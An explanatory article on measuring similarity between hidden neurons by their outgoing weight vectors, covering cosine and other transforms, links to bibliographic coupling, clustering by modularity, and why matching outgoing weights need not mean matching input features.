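# Comparing neurons in a hidden layer by their outgoing weights

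## Hidden neurons and their outgoing weights

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, or units, and each neuron holds one number, its activity. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers. A hidden neuron receives activities from the previous layer through its incoming weights and passes its own activity to the next layer through its outgoing weights. The activities change with every input, while the weights stay fixed after training.

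Researchers usually study what a hidden neuron does by finding which inputs, such as images or words, make it active. They can also look at its outgoing weights, which show what later units the neuron raises or lowers, and by how much. When two neurons have outgoing weights in the same proportions, they push the next layer in the same direction, and anyone who has the weights can check this without running the network. It is much less obvious that two such neurons also detect related things in the input.

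### A network with four hidden neurons

Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, a hidden layer of four neurons, and a next layer of four units. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by its incoming weights, adds the products and a constant (its bias), and applies a nonlinear function to the sum, which is called the pre-activation. One common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), ReLU(a) = max(0, a), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The older sigmoid function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), maps every number to a value between 0 and 1. Doubling a positive pre-activation doubles the activity of a ReLU neuron but not that of a sigmoid neuron.

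Let the four neurons use ReLU and compute the following:

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₂)
- h₃ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- h₄ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The incoming weight vector of neuron 3 is then (1, 1), with a bias of −1, and that of neuron 4 is (−1, 1). The four activities together form the vector h. From it the next layer computes its own pre-activations:

z = Wh + b

Here b holds the biases of the next layer, and W is a matrix with one row for each next-layer unit and one column for each hidden neuron. Suppose it looks like this:

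| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight to unit 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Weight to unit 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Weight to unit 3 | −1 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| Weight to unit 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A row contains everything that one next-layer unit reads, so it is that unit's incoming weight vector. A column contains everything that one hidden neuron sends. Column i is the outgoing weight vector of neuron i, written w_i. The same equation, column by column, is

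z = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + h₃w₃ + h₄w₄ + b

which makes the role of the outgoing vector plain: each neuron adds its own fixed vector to z, scaled by its current activity. For the input (1, 2) the activities are 1, 2, 2 and 1, and with zero biases z comes to (8, 6, −4, 2).

Neurons 1 and 2 both raise unit 1 and lower unit 3 in the ratio of 2 to −1, and w₂ is twice w₁. An activity of 2 in neuron 1 therefore has the same effect on the next layer as an activity of 1 in neuron 2. Neuron 4 acts on the same two units with the signs reversed, and neuron 3 shares no target with the others. The cosine of the angle between two columns expresses each comparison as a single number, which is 1 for neurons 1 and 2, −1 for neurons 1 and 4, and 0 for neurons 1 and 3.

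Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. The gradient of the loss is the list of its derivatives with respect to the weights, and each training step moves the weights slightly in the opposite direction. A Jacobian is the table of derivatives for a function with several outputs, with one entry for each pair of output and input. The Jacobian of z with respect to h is W for every input. Past the next nonlinear function, the Jacobian can vary with the input because the derivatives depend on which units are active. The last layer of a classifier or a language model produces logits, one unbounded score for each class or each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so logits of 2 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12.

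### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input represented by a single neuron or by a direction, which is a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a clear example, the curve detectors in an early layer of the image classifier InceptionV1. These neurons respond to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels, each at its own orientation. The paper gives seven arguments that they detect curves, most of which concern the images that excite the neurons or their incoming weights. One argument, which the paper calls feature use, instead concerns the later neurons that rely on the curve detectors (their "clients"). These respond to circles, spirals and curved surfaces, all of which involve curves. Feature use is an inference about what a neuron detects based on where it sends its activity,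 though here six other arguments support the same conclusion.

Some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. Olah and colleagues also describe an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and they found no subtle common property behind the three. Polysemantic neurons make weights harder to interpret. If a neuron that responds to five features connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations. A neuron also has only one outgoing vector, so it adds the same w_i to the next layer whether a cat or a car activated it.

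The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has neurons by using overlapping directions. One layer of InceptionV1 contains a fairly pure car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mainly detect dogs. Later layers can still separate the two because cars and dogs seldom appear together. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) deliberately produced superposition by training small networks to compress five artificial features of differing importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored more than two, but with interference, meaning that one active feature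 looked like faint activity in others.

Superposition, which concerns a whole space of activities, is easily confused with polysemanticity, which concerns a single neuron. Word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model, can hold features in superposition even though they contain no neurons in the strict sense. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it is "very unclear" how much of their toy results carries over to real networks, but there is more direct evidence that real neurons are polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the Alignment Forum, collects several studies of this, including one of a small language model whose neurons, according to the post, fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

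### Neurons in a transformer

In the four-neuron network, a hidden neuron's activity goes only to the next layer. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, instead keep a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer adds its output to this vector, and all later layers read from it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel between layers.

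Attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers both use the residual stream. Attention layers carry information from one token's position to another, while MLP layers process each position separately and contain the neurons. *Gears Level Mental Models of Transformer Interpretability* explains that the first linear map of an MLP reads from the residual stream and the second writes back into it. An MLP neuron's incoming vector is therefore a row of the first matrix, and its outgoing vector is a column of the second. As in the small network, each neuron contributes its activity times its outgoing vector. *The Additivity of the Residual Stream* (2026) works through this for attention as well.

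The entries of the outgoing vector mean something different in a transformer. In the four-neuron network, the third entry of w₁ is the weight from neuron 1 to unit 3. In a transformer, it is the amount added to the third coordinate of the residual stream, which need not correspond to a neuron. In principle, one could transform all the vectors in the stream and undo the transformation in every weight matrix that reads from it. The model would then behave identically with different coordinates. This assumes that nothing else processes the coordinates, but real models often normalise the vector before reading it. The individual entries therefore have little meaning on their own, and the direction of the whole vector matters only in relation to whatever reads it later, which may be a neuron in the next layer, an attention layer ten layers on, or the final map to the logits.

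### Reading meaning from weights

The idea of understanding a network by looking at its weights is older than transformers, but for a long time people rarely applied it beyond the first layer. The first layer of an image network is easy to study because its weights connect directly to the red, green and blue channels, so one can display them as small pictures. In *Visualizing Weights*, Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) expressed some surprise that the weights of deeper layers had received so little attention. They described weights as what one ultimately has to understand, like the instructions of a compiled computer program. They also noted that an artificial network's weights show which neurons connect, whether each connection excites or inhibits, and how strongly, while a map of a brain's connections shows neuroscientists only which neurons connect.

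A weight of 0.7 between two neurons is impossible to interpret without knowing what the neurons respond to. Voss and colleagues therefore attached a feature visualization to each end of the connection, which is an image that a computer has optimised to excite the neuron as strongly as possible. With these images, a reader can see that the weights of one InceptionV1 neuron describe a car, with windows in the upper part and wheels below. They compared the images to the variable names that a programmer assigns while taking a compiled program apart.

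Two difficulties from that work apply directly to comparing outgoing weights. First, neurons often influence each other across several layers. To capture this, Voss and colleagues multiplied successive weight matrices together, ignoring the nonlinear functions in between or replacing them with linear ones. The results can be misleading. For example, some boundary detectors respond both to a change from fine to coarse texture and to the reverse change. The two cases cancel in the multiplied weights, so the detectors appear to have no connection to fine texture, although it excites them in one context and inhibits them in another. Second, there are so many weights that the usual practice was to look at only the largest, leaving a long tail of small ones. Voss and colleagues did not know how much that tail contains.

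Their examples mostly explain a neuron by its inputs. Reading the columns of W instead of the rows explains it by the units it affects, but a list of strong outgoing weights is likewise meaningful only to someone who knows what those units do. Comparing two columns doesn't require that knowledge. We can see that neurons 1 and 2 above have the same targets in the same proportions without knowing what units 1 and 3 are for.

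The more recent *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives a reason for caution about this convenience. Weights are attractive as a description that holds in every context, but many of them have little useful effect. The researchers studied a one-layer transformer and re-expressed its computation as direct weights between tokens, features and logits. The largest such weight from the token "IN" to a logit favours the continuation "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so whenever that weight changes the prediction it makes it worse. The likely cause is that all the direct weights, roughly 331 million of them, have to pass through a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. Removing the least effective 70% of the weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats, but the researchers could not identify those weights by size alone and had to measure effects over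 some 537 million tokens.

### Why compare neurons without data

Large networks require a lot of labelling, which is one reason to accept such risks. GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,000 neurons by the count in *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, and researchers have used a later model, GPT-4, to write short explanations for its neurons. If neurons came in groups, one could label a group at a time, or at least check the labels within a group against each other. Grouping neurons by activity is possible but laborious, whereas comparing the outgoing weights of every pair in a layer takes one matrix multiplication. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* correlated the activities of every pair of neurons across five separately trained models over 100 million tokens, and found that between 1 and 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts. It then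 used patterns in the weights to work out the roles of those neurons.

Other researchers want to find modules, parts of a network that do separate jobs. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, treat a module as a group of hidden units that function alike and differ from the units outside the group. Using this definition to find modules requires first deciding what makes two units alike. They note that Watanabe and colleagues had earlier clustered units by their combined incoming and outgoing weights to simplify trained networks.

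A related reason to compare outgoing weights is to find redundancy. In *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out that many of a network's parameters play no part in its computation and make it harder to reverse-engineer. One source of this redundancy is linear dependence between the activities in a layer. If neuron j's activity is always c times neuron i's, one can delete neuron j and add c times w_j to w_i without changing z. Proportional outgoing vectors create another kind of redundancy. In the four-neuron network, the next layer receives h₁ and h₂ only through the sum h₁ + 2h₂, so the two neurons' effects on it are indistinguishable. Both neurons are still needed, though. Without neuron 2, for example, the network loses its response to x₂ whenever neurons 3 and 4 are silent.

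Comparing neurons by their outgoing weights also avoids the need to choose a dataset. The similarity between two neurons' activities depends on the inputs used to measure it. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to both cats and cars. On a collection of photographs without cars, it would look like a cat neuron and correlate more closely with real cat detectors than it does on a mixed collection, but its outgoing weights would be the same for both collections.

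All of these uses depend on whether two neurons that send their activity to the same places in the same proportions compute related features. The curve detectors of InceptionV1 suggest that they might, since neurons that detect curves at different orientations feed the same circle detectors. The four-neuron network is a constructed counterexample, in which neurons 1 and 2 have perfectly matching outgoing weights, but one responds only to x₁ and the other only to x₂, and these inputs may be unrelated. The equation z = Wh + b allows both cases because it doesn't constrain how the hidden neurons compute h. Any link between a neuron's outgoing weights and what it detects must therefore come from training or from the task.

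## Turning outgoing weights into a similarity score

Looking for such a link in a real layer, which may have thousands of neurons, requires a number for every pair. A common way to get one starts with a transform T, a rule that changes the outgoing vectors before the comparison or leaves them as they are. Apply T to both vectors and take the dot product of the results, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. Then divide by the two norms, where the norm ‖v‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries:

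s_ij = T(w_i) · T(w_j) / (‖T(w_i)‖ ‖T(w_j)‖)

If T changes nothing, s_ij is the cosine of the angle between the two outgoing vectors. The Gram matrix G = WᵀW contains the dot products of all pairs in a layer, with G_ij = w_i · w_j. Its diagonal entries are squared norms, so the cosine is also G_ij / √(G_ii G_jj). From here on, "outgoing similarity" means this cosine unless another transform is named.

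Four neurons, each with weights to four next-layer units, will serve as the example:

- A = (2, 1, 0, 0)
- B = (4, 2, 0, 0)
- C = (−2, −1, 0, 0)
- D = (1, −2, 0, 0)

B is A at twice the strength, and C is A with the signs reversed. D acts on the same two units as A, but it raises one and lowers the other. The cosine of A and B is (8 + 2) / (√5 × √20) = 1. For A and C it is −1, and for A and D it is (2 − 2) / 5 = 0.

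### What the cosine measures

A cosine of 1 means that w_j = c·w_i for some positive c, as for neurons 1 and 2 in the earlier network. A change in neuron j then has the same effect on the pre-activations z as a change c times as large in neuron i. This holds for changes of any size because z is linear in h. In a plain feedforward network, every later layer depends only on z, so the two changes also have the same effect on those layers. At a cosine of −1, an increase in one neuron has the same effect as a decrease in the other, although a ReLU neuron whose activation is already 0 cannot decrease further.

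For values in between, we can split w_j into a part along w_i and a part at right angles to it. If the cosine is s, the first part accounts for a fraction s² of the squared length of w_j. A suitably scaled change in neuron i can reproduce only that part of neuron j's effect. This leaves 36% of the squared effect unmatched at a cosine of 0.8 and 75% at 0.5, so a cosine of 0.5 is a much weaker match than one might expect.

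Two neurons can have a cosine of 0 because they have no targets in common, like neurons 1 and 3 in the earlier network, or because the products of their weights cancel. A and D have the same two targets. Their weights to unit 1 have the same sign and their weights to unit 2 have opposite signs, so the products, 2 and −2, cancel. Some of the other transforms distinguish these two cases.

### Other transforms and what they assume

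| Transform | A and B | A and C | A and D | What the score compares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cosine) | 1 | −1 | 0 | Direction of the effect on the next layer |
| Centring (Pearson correlation) | 1 | −1 | 0.21 | Effect on each unit relative to the average unit |
| Square | 1 | 1 | 0.47 | Division of squared weight among the units |
| Absolute value | 1 | 1 | 0.80 | Strength of the effect on each unit, up or down |
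| Positive part | 1 | undefined | 0.89 | Units that the neurons raise |
| Presence or absence | 1 | 1 | 1 | Set of units that the neurons affect |

Centring subtracts the mean of a vector's own entries from each entry. A has a mean of 0.75 and becomes (1.25, 0.25, −0.75, −0.75), while D becomes (1.25, −1.75, 0.25, 0.25). The cosine of the centred vectors is the Pearson correlation of the original ones. This correlation is the right comparison when adding the same amount to every target makes no difference, as with logits, where softmax gives the same probabilities if every logit rises by 1. When the targets are ordinary hidden units, raising all of them equally has a real effect, which centring removes from the comparison.

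Researchers who map scientific literatures have argued about this choice for years. Egghe and Leydesdorff (2009), in *The relation between Pearson's correlation coefficient r and Salton's cosine measure*, review the dispute, which began with the objection that Pearson correlation is sensitive to added zeros. The cosine is not. They also derive a formula that converts one measure into the other:

r = n / (√(n − a²) √(n − b²)) × (cos − ab/n)

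Here n is the number of entries, and a and b are the sum of each vector's entries divided by its norm. Their derivation assumes positive entries, but the algebra also works for weights of both signs. For A and D, ab is −0.6, which gives the correlation of 0.21 in the table. If the next layer had 96 more units that neither neuron affected, the correlation would fall to 0.006, while the cosine would stay at 0. When positive and negative weights roughly balance, a and b are small, so the correlation and cosine are nearly equal.

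With only two target units, every centred vector has the form (d, −d), so any two score 1 or −1 unless one of them is zero. *Neural Networks, More than you wanted to Show*, a series of forum posts by Hobson (2022), contains such a network, with 20 ReLU neurons and two softmax outputs for whether a point lies inside or outside a circle. The posts do not score pairs of neurons by their outgoing weights, but they describe what each group of neurons does. Four neurons push every point towards "inside", and the others each cut off the region beyond some edge of the circle. Two neurons that cut off opposite edges by pushing towards "outside" would therefore have a centred score of 1, although they respond to opposite sides of the input.

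Another kind of centring subtracts the layer's average outgoing vector from every neuron's vector. The average of A, B, C and D is (1.25, 0, 0, 0). Subtracting it changes A to (0.75, 1, 0, 0) and D to (−0.25, −2, 0, 0), and their cosine drops from 0 to −0.87. This removes an effect that all the neurons share, but also makes each pair's score depend on the rest of the layer.

Squaring the weights gives large ones more influence. A has four fifths of its squared weight on unit 1 and one fifth on unit 2, while D has the reverse, so their similarity score is 0.47. Absolute values treat large and small weights more evenly and give 0.80. Keeping only the positive weights assumes that the units a neuron raises matter and the ones it lowers do not. This could be reasonable if the target units are ReLUs that are usually inactive, since lowering an inactive unit has no effect. For D, however, it discards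 the strongest weight, −2, and leaves (1, 0, 0, 0), which is similar to A. C has no positive weights, so its score with any neuron is zero divided by zero.

One can also give some target units more influence than others. Multiplying entry k of each vector by √m_k makes unit k count m_k times in the dot product. If unit 1 counts four times as much as unit 2, the score of A and D rises from 0 to 0.51. If unit 2 counts four times as much as unit 1, the score falls to −0.51. Using the plain cosine is also a choice about influence, since it counts every unit equally, however much later layers use it.

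### Shared targets and bibliographic coupling

The crudest transform records only whether a connection exists. *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino, 2017) sets an entry to 1 if the absolute weight reaches a threshold and to 0 otherwise. The choice of threshold can change the scores considerably. At 0.5, A, B, C and D all become (1, 1, 0, 0), so every pair scores 1. At 1.5, A becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and D becomes (0, 1, 0, 0), so they score 0. B keeps both connections, so A and B score only 0.71, even though one is an exact multiple of the other.

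With entries of 0 and 1, the dot product is the number of shared targets. Researchers have long used the same count to compare publications, and call it bibliographic coupling. Two works are coupled if they both cite a third work, an idea that *On Fractional Approach to Analysis of Linked Networks* (2019) credits to Kessler (1963). *StatCite* (2026), which describes a dataset of citations in statistics, explains that if M is a matrix with M_pq = 1 when work p cites work q, the coupling counts are the entries of MMᵀ. The related matrix MᵀM contains co-citation counts, the number of works that cite both members of a pair. WᵀW corresponds to MMᵀ because W lists a neuron's targets in a column, whereas M lists a work's references in a row. Comparing outgoing weights is therefore like bibliographic coupling, and comparing incoming weights is like co-citation.

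Long bibliographies share more references by chance, so the raw count needs correcting. *Axiomatic Ranking of Network Role Similarity* (2011) describes a common correction, the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the number of shared references by the number of distinct references across both lists. For A and B at the threshold of 1.5, it gives 0.5, compared with 0.71 for the cosine. The analogy with citations is limited because weights, unlike citations, have signs and can raise or lower their targets.

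### What dropping the signs loses

A and C score 1 under the square, absolute-value and presence transforms, but they have opposite effects on the next layer. If both neurons have an activity of 1, they add (2, 1, 0, 0) and (−2, −1, 0, 0) to the next layer, which sum to zero. A reader who saw only the score might mistake them for copies of the same neuron.

Grouping such neurons is still sometimes useful. A ReLU neuron cannot have a negative activity, so a network that needs to pass on a quantity x of either sign can use two neurons, one computing ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x). If their outgoing vectors are w and −w, the pair contributes xw to the next layer, because ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x. The outgoing vectors have a cosine of −1 and the neurons are never active together, but they represent the same quantity, one when x is positive and the other when it is negative.

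Taking the absolute value of the finished cosine is a better way to group these pairs than taking the absolute value of each weight first. Both methods give A and C a score of 1, but for A and D the absolute cosine is 0, while using absolute weights gives 0.80. Lange and colleagues also take the absolute value last in one of their measures of how hidden units affect the output. They multiply the Jacobian of the logits by its own transpose, average over inputs, and then take the absolute value of each entry. For the last hidden layer that Jacobian is W, so the measure is the absolute value of each entry of WᵀW, which becomes the absolute cosine after normalisation.

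Dropping the signs of individual weights also raises the scores of unrelated neurons, because no product can be negative and cancel another. Centring after taking absolute values removes some of this increase, reducing the score for A and D from 0.80 to 0.64, but no later step can recover the signs. A sensible compromise is to keep the signed cosine in the table and report the absolute-value score beside it. A pair with a signed score of 0 and an absolute-value score of 0.80 has overlapping targets on which the two effects cancel, while a pair with 0 for both has no targets in common.

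### Weights and activities as separate factors

None of these scores involves the neurons' activities, but the effect of a layer on the next one depends on both. Without the biases, the hidden layer contributes Wh to the next layer's pre-activations. The squared length of this contribution is the dot product of the sum h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … with itself. Multiplying out gives one term for each pair of neurons:

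‖Wh‖² = Σ_ij h_i h_j (w_i · w_j) = Σ_ij G_ij h_i h_j

Now average over inputs, writing E for the average. The weights are the same for every input, so G_ij comes out of the average:

E‖Wh‖² = Σ_ij G_ij E[h_i h_j]

Each term is the product of G_ij, which depends only on the outgoing weights, and E[h_i h_j], which depends only on the activities. For a layer with only two neurons, each with an average squared activity of 1, the table shows the average squared contribution when they are never active together (E[h_i h_j] = 0) and when their activities are always equal (E[h_i h_j] = 1).

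| Pair | Never active together | Always equally active |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 25 | 45 |
| A and C | 10 | 0 |
| A and D | 10 | 10 |

The outgoing weights are the same in both columns. They determine what happens when two neurons are active together, but not how often that happens. When both neurons in a pair are active, A and B reinforce each other, A and C cancel, and A and D add up as if they were independent. Replacing W with any other matrix of the same shape changes G but leaves the hidden activities unchanged. Neither factor determines the other, so a high outgoing similarity does not by itself imply a high activation similarity.

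Subtracting each neuron's mean activity gives the same formula, with covariances in place of E[h_i h_j]. Apart from signs and normalisation, the two factors are then two of the measures that Lange and colleagues compare. The activity factor is their covariance measure, and for the last hidden layer, the weight factor is their measure based on the Jacobian of the logits.

Whether one neuron can replace several depends mainly on the activity factor. Kuniya and Ohkubo (2026), in *Neuron merging via inverse-activation regression for post-training compression of sigmoid neural networks*, replace each group of neurons with a single representative. In one version of their method, the representative's outgoing vector is the sum of the group's outgoing vectors, which they note is accurate when the neurons respond similarly. The outgoing vectors can point in any direction, as in the earlier case of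 two neurons with proportional activities.

This is why a cosine of 1 has a different consequence for incoming weights. *An overview of condensation phenomenon in deep learning* (2025), which is about how neurons in a layer tend to form groups with similar outputs during training, also measures similarity by the cosine between weight vectors, but it uses incoming weights. If two ReLU neurons have incoming weights with a cosine of 1, and biases in the same proportion as those weights, their activities are proportional for every input and they can act as one. A and B have proportional effects, but their activities may differ, so both may still be needed.

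### Dot product or cosine

The dot product G_ij is the cosine multiplied by both norms, so a neuron with large outgoing weights can have a large dot product with many others simply because its vector is long. This can make the dot product a strange measure of similarity. The dot product of A with itself is 5, but with B it is 10, so by this measure A is more similar to B than to itself.

The cosine has the opposite weakness because it ignores the size of the weights. A neuron with outgoing weights (0.002, 0.001, 0, 0) has a cosine of 1 with A, though at equal activity its effect is a thousand times smaller. If training left those weights near zero because the neuron was of little use, their direction may be mostly noise, but it affects the cosine as much as the direction of large weights would. The cosine is undefined for a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

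Lange and colleagues did not want a few highly variable units to dominate a score for the whole layer, but they also cited an argument that differences in size are meaningful. They ran every measure with and without normalisation, and put a small lower limit on the denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero. Normalisation usually made little difference to the clusters, though it mattered more for the downstream measures when training penalised large weights strongly. These results come from small networks that classify handwritten digits, so they are weak evidence about layers where the norms vary widely.

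The cosine is better for finding neurons whose effects are interchangeable up to scale. The dot product, combined with the activities as in the identity above, is better for estimating how much two neurons reinforce or cancel each other. The norm alone isn't a reliable measure of importance, since a neuron with small outgoing weights may have large activities, and one can shift scale between a ReLU neuron's incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's output. A table of cosines with the norms beside it retains everything in G.

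### From a table of scores to groups of neurons

We can compare all the neurons in a layer at once by dividing each column of W by its norm, then multiplying the transpose of the resulting matrix by the matrix itself. The product is a square table of cosines with 1s on the diagonal. The table usually looks like noise when the neurons are in the order the network happens to store them. Clustering assigns the neurons to groups so that scores are high within groups and low between them. Reordering the rows and columns so that each group's members are side by side makes the groups appear as blocks along the diagonal.

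Most methods for finding groups in a network look for nodes with many links to each other. Watanabe and colleagues point out that this fails for a layered network, because neurons in the same layer have no direct links. A similarity score can be used as the link between two neurons instead. According to the survey *Clustering and Community Detection in Directed Networks* (2013), Satuluri and Parthasarathy used this approach for directed networks in general. They combined the bibliographic coupling and co-citation matrices into a new network that links nodes with shared targets or shared sources, even if the original network doesn't.

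Lange and colleagues cluster their similarity tables by maximising modularity, Q. They set the diagonal to zero and divide the table by its sum, so that the entries add up to 1. For each group, they take the share of the total similarity that lies within the group and subtract the share expected by chance, which is the square of the group's share of the row totals. Q is the sum of these differences. Putting all the neurons in one group always gives Q = 0. Finding the best grouping exactly is computationally infeasible for large layers, so they approximate it. They first split the neurons repeatedly according to the signs of eigenvectors of the table (after subtracting the expected similarities), and then reassign randomly chosen neurons one at a time.

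We can add a fifth neuron, E = (2, −4, 0, 0), which is twice D. With absolute cosines, A, B and C all score 1 with one another, D and E score 1, and every other pair scores 0. The group {A, B, C} accounts for three quarters of the row totals and {D, E} for one quarter, so Q = 1 − (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.38. Setting negative cosines to 0 instead separates C from A and B, and the groups {A, B} and {D, E} give Q = 0.5. If we take the absolute values of the weights first, each of the six pairs between {A, B, C} and {D, E} scores 0.80, and splitting the neurons into those two groups gives Q = −0.07, which is worse than no split. The treatment of signs alone determines whether these five neurons form two groups, two groups and a leftover neuron, or no clear groups.

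The chance level in Q is another assumption. It comes from the study of networks with random links, and Lange and colleagues caution that it may not suit functionally similar neurons. Similarity scores constrain one another in a way that random links do not. For example, if neurons A and B have a cosine of 1, they must have the same cosine with any third neuron.

At intermediate values the constraint is much looser, so simpler methods can group dissimilar neurons. For example, the neuron F = (3, −1, 0, 0), the sum of A and D, has a cosine of 0.71 with each of them, while A and D have a cosine of 0 with each other. A method that links every pair above 0.7 and treats all connected neurons as one group would put A and D together because both link to F. It is therefore worth checking the scores of all pairs in a group before giving the group a single label.

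Some methods find groups without comparing neurons pair by pair. Watanabe and colleagues fit a statistical model in which the members of a group have the same probabilities of connecting to each unit in the layer below and the layer above. Kuniya and Ohkubo represent each neuron by a vector of its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, with every entry standardised across the layer. They group these vectors with k-means, which alternates between assigning each vector to the nearest of k centres and moving each centre to the mean of its assigned vectors. In preliminary experiments on small sigmoid networks, they found that the outgoing weights helped to detect similar neurons. But the outgoing weights affect the grouping much more in some layers than in others. They make up 1,024 of the 1,809 entries in the first hidden layer, but only 10 of 1,035 in the last hidden layer, which feeds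 ten outputs, so the groups there depend almost entirely on the incoming weights.

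## Three meanings of functional similarity

Whether the neurons in a group have similar functions depends on what "function" means. People use the word for at least three different claims about a pair of neurons:

- They respond to the same inputs. In the exact case, one neuron's activity is a fixed positive multiple of the other's on every input.
- They have the same effect on what follows. In the exact case, one outgoing weight vector is a positive multiple of the other.
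- One can replace the other. It is then possible to delete one neuron and adjust the remaining weights so that the network's output stays the same on every relevant input.

Activation similarity measures the extent to which two neurons respond to the same inputs. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured it by the correlation between the neurons' activities, because correlation does not depend on the scale of either neuron. Outgoing similarity measures the extent to which two neurons have the same effect. Neuroscientists make a similar distinction between a neuron's receptive field, the stimuli that affect it, and its projective field, the neurons it affects. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) attributes neural function to both.

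Replaceability depends on which inputs are relevant. *Scaling Up Exact Neural Network Compression by ReLU Stability* (Serra, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) calls two networks locally equivalent on a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. For an image classifier, the set might contain every image with pixel values between 0 and 1.

A neuron that responds exactly like another is always replaceable, but no other implication among the three claims holds in general. The table shows four pairs of neurons that satisfy different combinations of the claims. In the table, x is a single number drawn from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, variance 1), and w is any nonzero vector.

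| Activities | Outgoing vectors | Activation correlation | Outgoing similarity | Can one neuron do the work of both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) | w, w | −0.47 | 1 | No |
| ReLU(x), ReLU(−x) | w, −w | −0.47 | −1 | No, unless x has a limit |
| ReLU(x), ReLU(x) | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| ReLU(x), ReLU(x) | w, w | 1 | 1 | Yes |

### Same effect, opposite inputs

Suppose x is the amount by which a room is warmer than it should be, so that a negative x means the room is too cold. ReLU(x) is then active when the room is too warm and ReLU(−x) when it is too cold. If both neurons have the outgoing vector w, they contribute

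ReLU(x)w + ReLU(−x)w = |x|w

to the next layer. This depends on how far the temperature is from its target but not on the direction of the error, which is all that an alarm needs. The two neurons have exactly the same effect, but they detect opposite conditions and are never active together.

Their activations have a correlation of about −0.47. Each neuron has a mean activity of 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and the product of their activities is always 0, so the covariance is 0 − 0.40², or about −0.16. Each neuron's mean squared activity is 0.5, so its variance is 0.5 − 0.40², or about 0.34. Dividing the covariance by the variance gives the correlation. It is not −1 because one neuron's activity still varies while the other's stays at 0.

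If the second outgoing vector is −w, as in the earlier example, the pair contributes xw and the outgoing similarity is −1, but the activities and their correlation stay the same. Knowing what two neurons detect therefore does not tell us whether their contributions reinforce or oppose each other.

Other measures of how two neurons respond give different results for this pair. Li and colleagues also tried mutual information, which measures how much the activity of one neuron reveals about the activity of the other. In their image classifiers, it produced much the same matches as correlation, with seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer unchanged. For ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), the mutual information is exactly one bit, because either neuron's activity determines the sign of x but gives no further information about the other neuron. Two identical neurons that are on or off with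 equal probability also have a mutual information of one bit. Mutual information therefore does not distinguish neurons that always fire together from neurons that never do.

Lange and colleagues used two upstream measures, which give different scores for the pair. The absolute covariance is 0.47 after normalisation. The other measure, the average product of the two activities' derivatives with respect to the input, is 0 because for any x, at least one of the two derivatives is 0. Both of their downstream measures give a normalised score of 1, as they do for any two neurons with the same outgoing vector (unless the measure is zero for both). Lange and colleagues also found little agreement between clusters from upstream and downstream measures in the small networks they trained.

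### Same inputs, different effects

Suppose two neurons both compute ReLU(x), but one has the outgoing vector (1, 0) and the other has (0, 1). They respond identically but affect different units, so their activation correlation is 1 and their outgoing similarity is 0. A single neuron with the outgoing vector (1, 1) could replace both.

The outgoing similarity of such duplicates is arbitrary, because the next layer receives only the sum of their contributions. Two neurons that both have outgoing vectors of (0.5, 0.5) would also add ReLU(x) to both units, as would a pair with (2, 2) and (−1, −1). The outgoing similarity is 0 for the original pair, 1 for the equal split and −1 for the last pair, yet all three versions compute the same function. *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (Farrugia-Roberts, 2023) describes all the ways to divide outgoing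 weights among redundant neurons in networks with one hidden layer. It also proves that, when a network has redundant neurons, a continuous path connects any two weight settings that compute the same function, and the function stays the same along that path. Training could therefore stop anywhere on the path with the same loss, unless it also penalised large weights or otherwise favoured some settings over others.

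The inputs that activate a single feature can also differ from the outputs it promotes. A neuron in a language model might respond to the word "New" and raise the logit for "York". *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) measures how much the two overlap for features from sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activities as a large set of rarely active features. Its input score is the fraction of the tokens most strongly activating a feature that are also among the tokens the feature most promotes when the final map to the logits is applied directly. The "New" neuron would have a low score.

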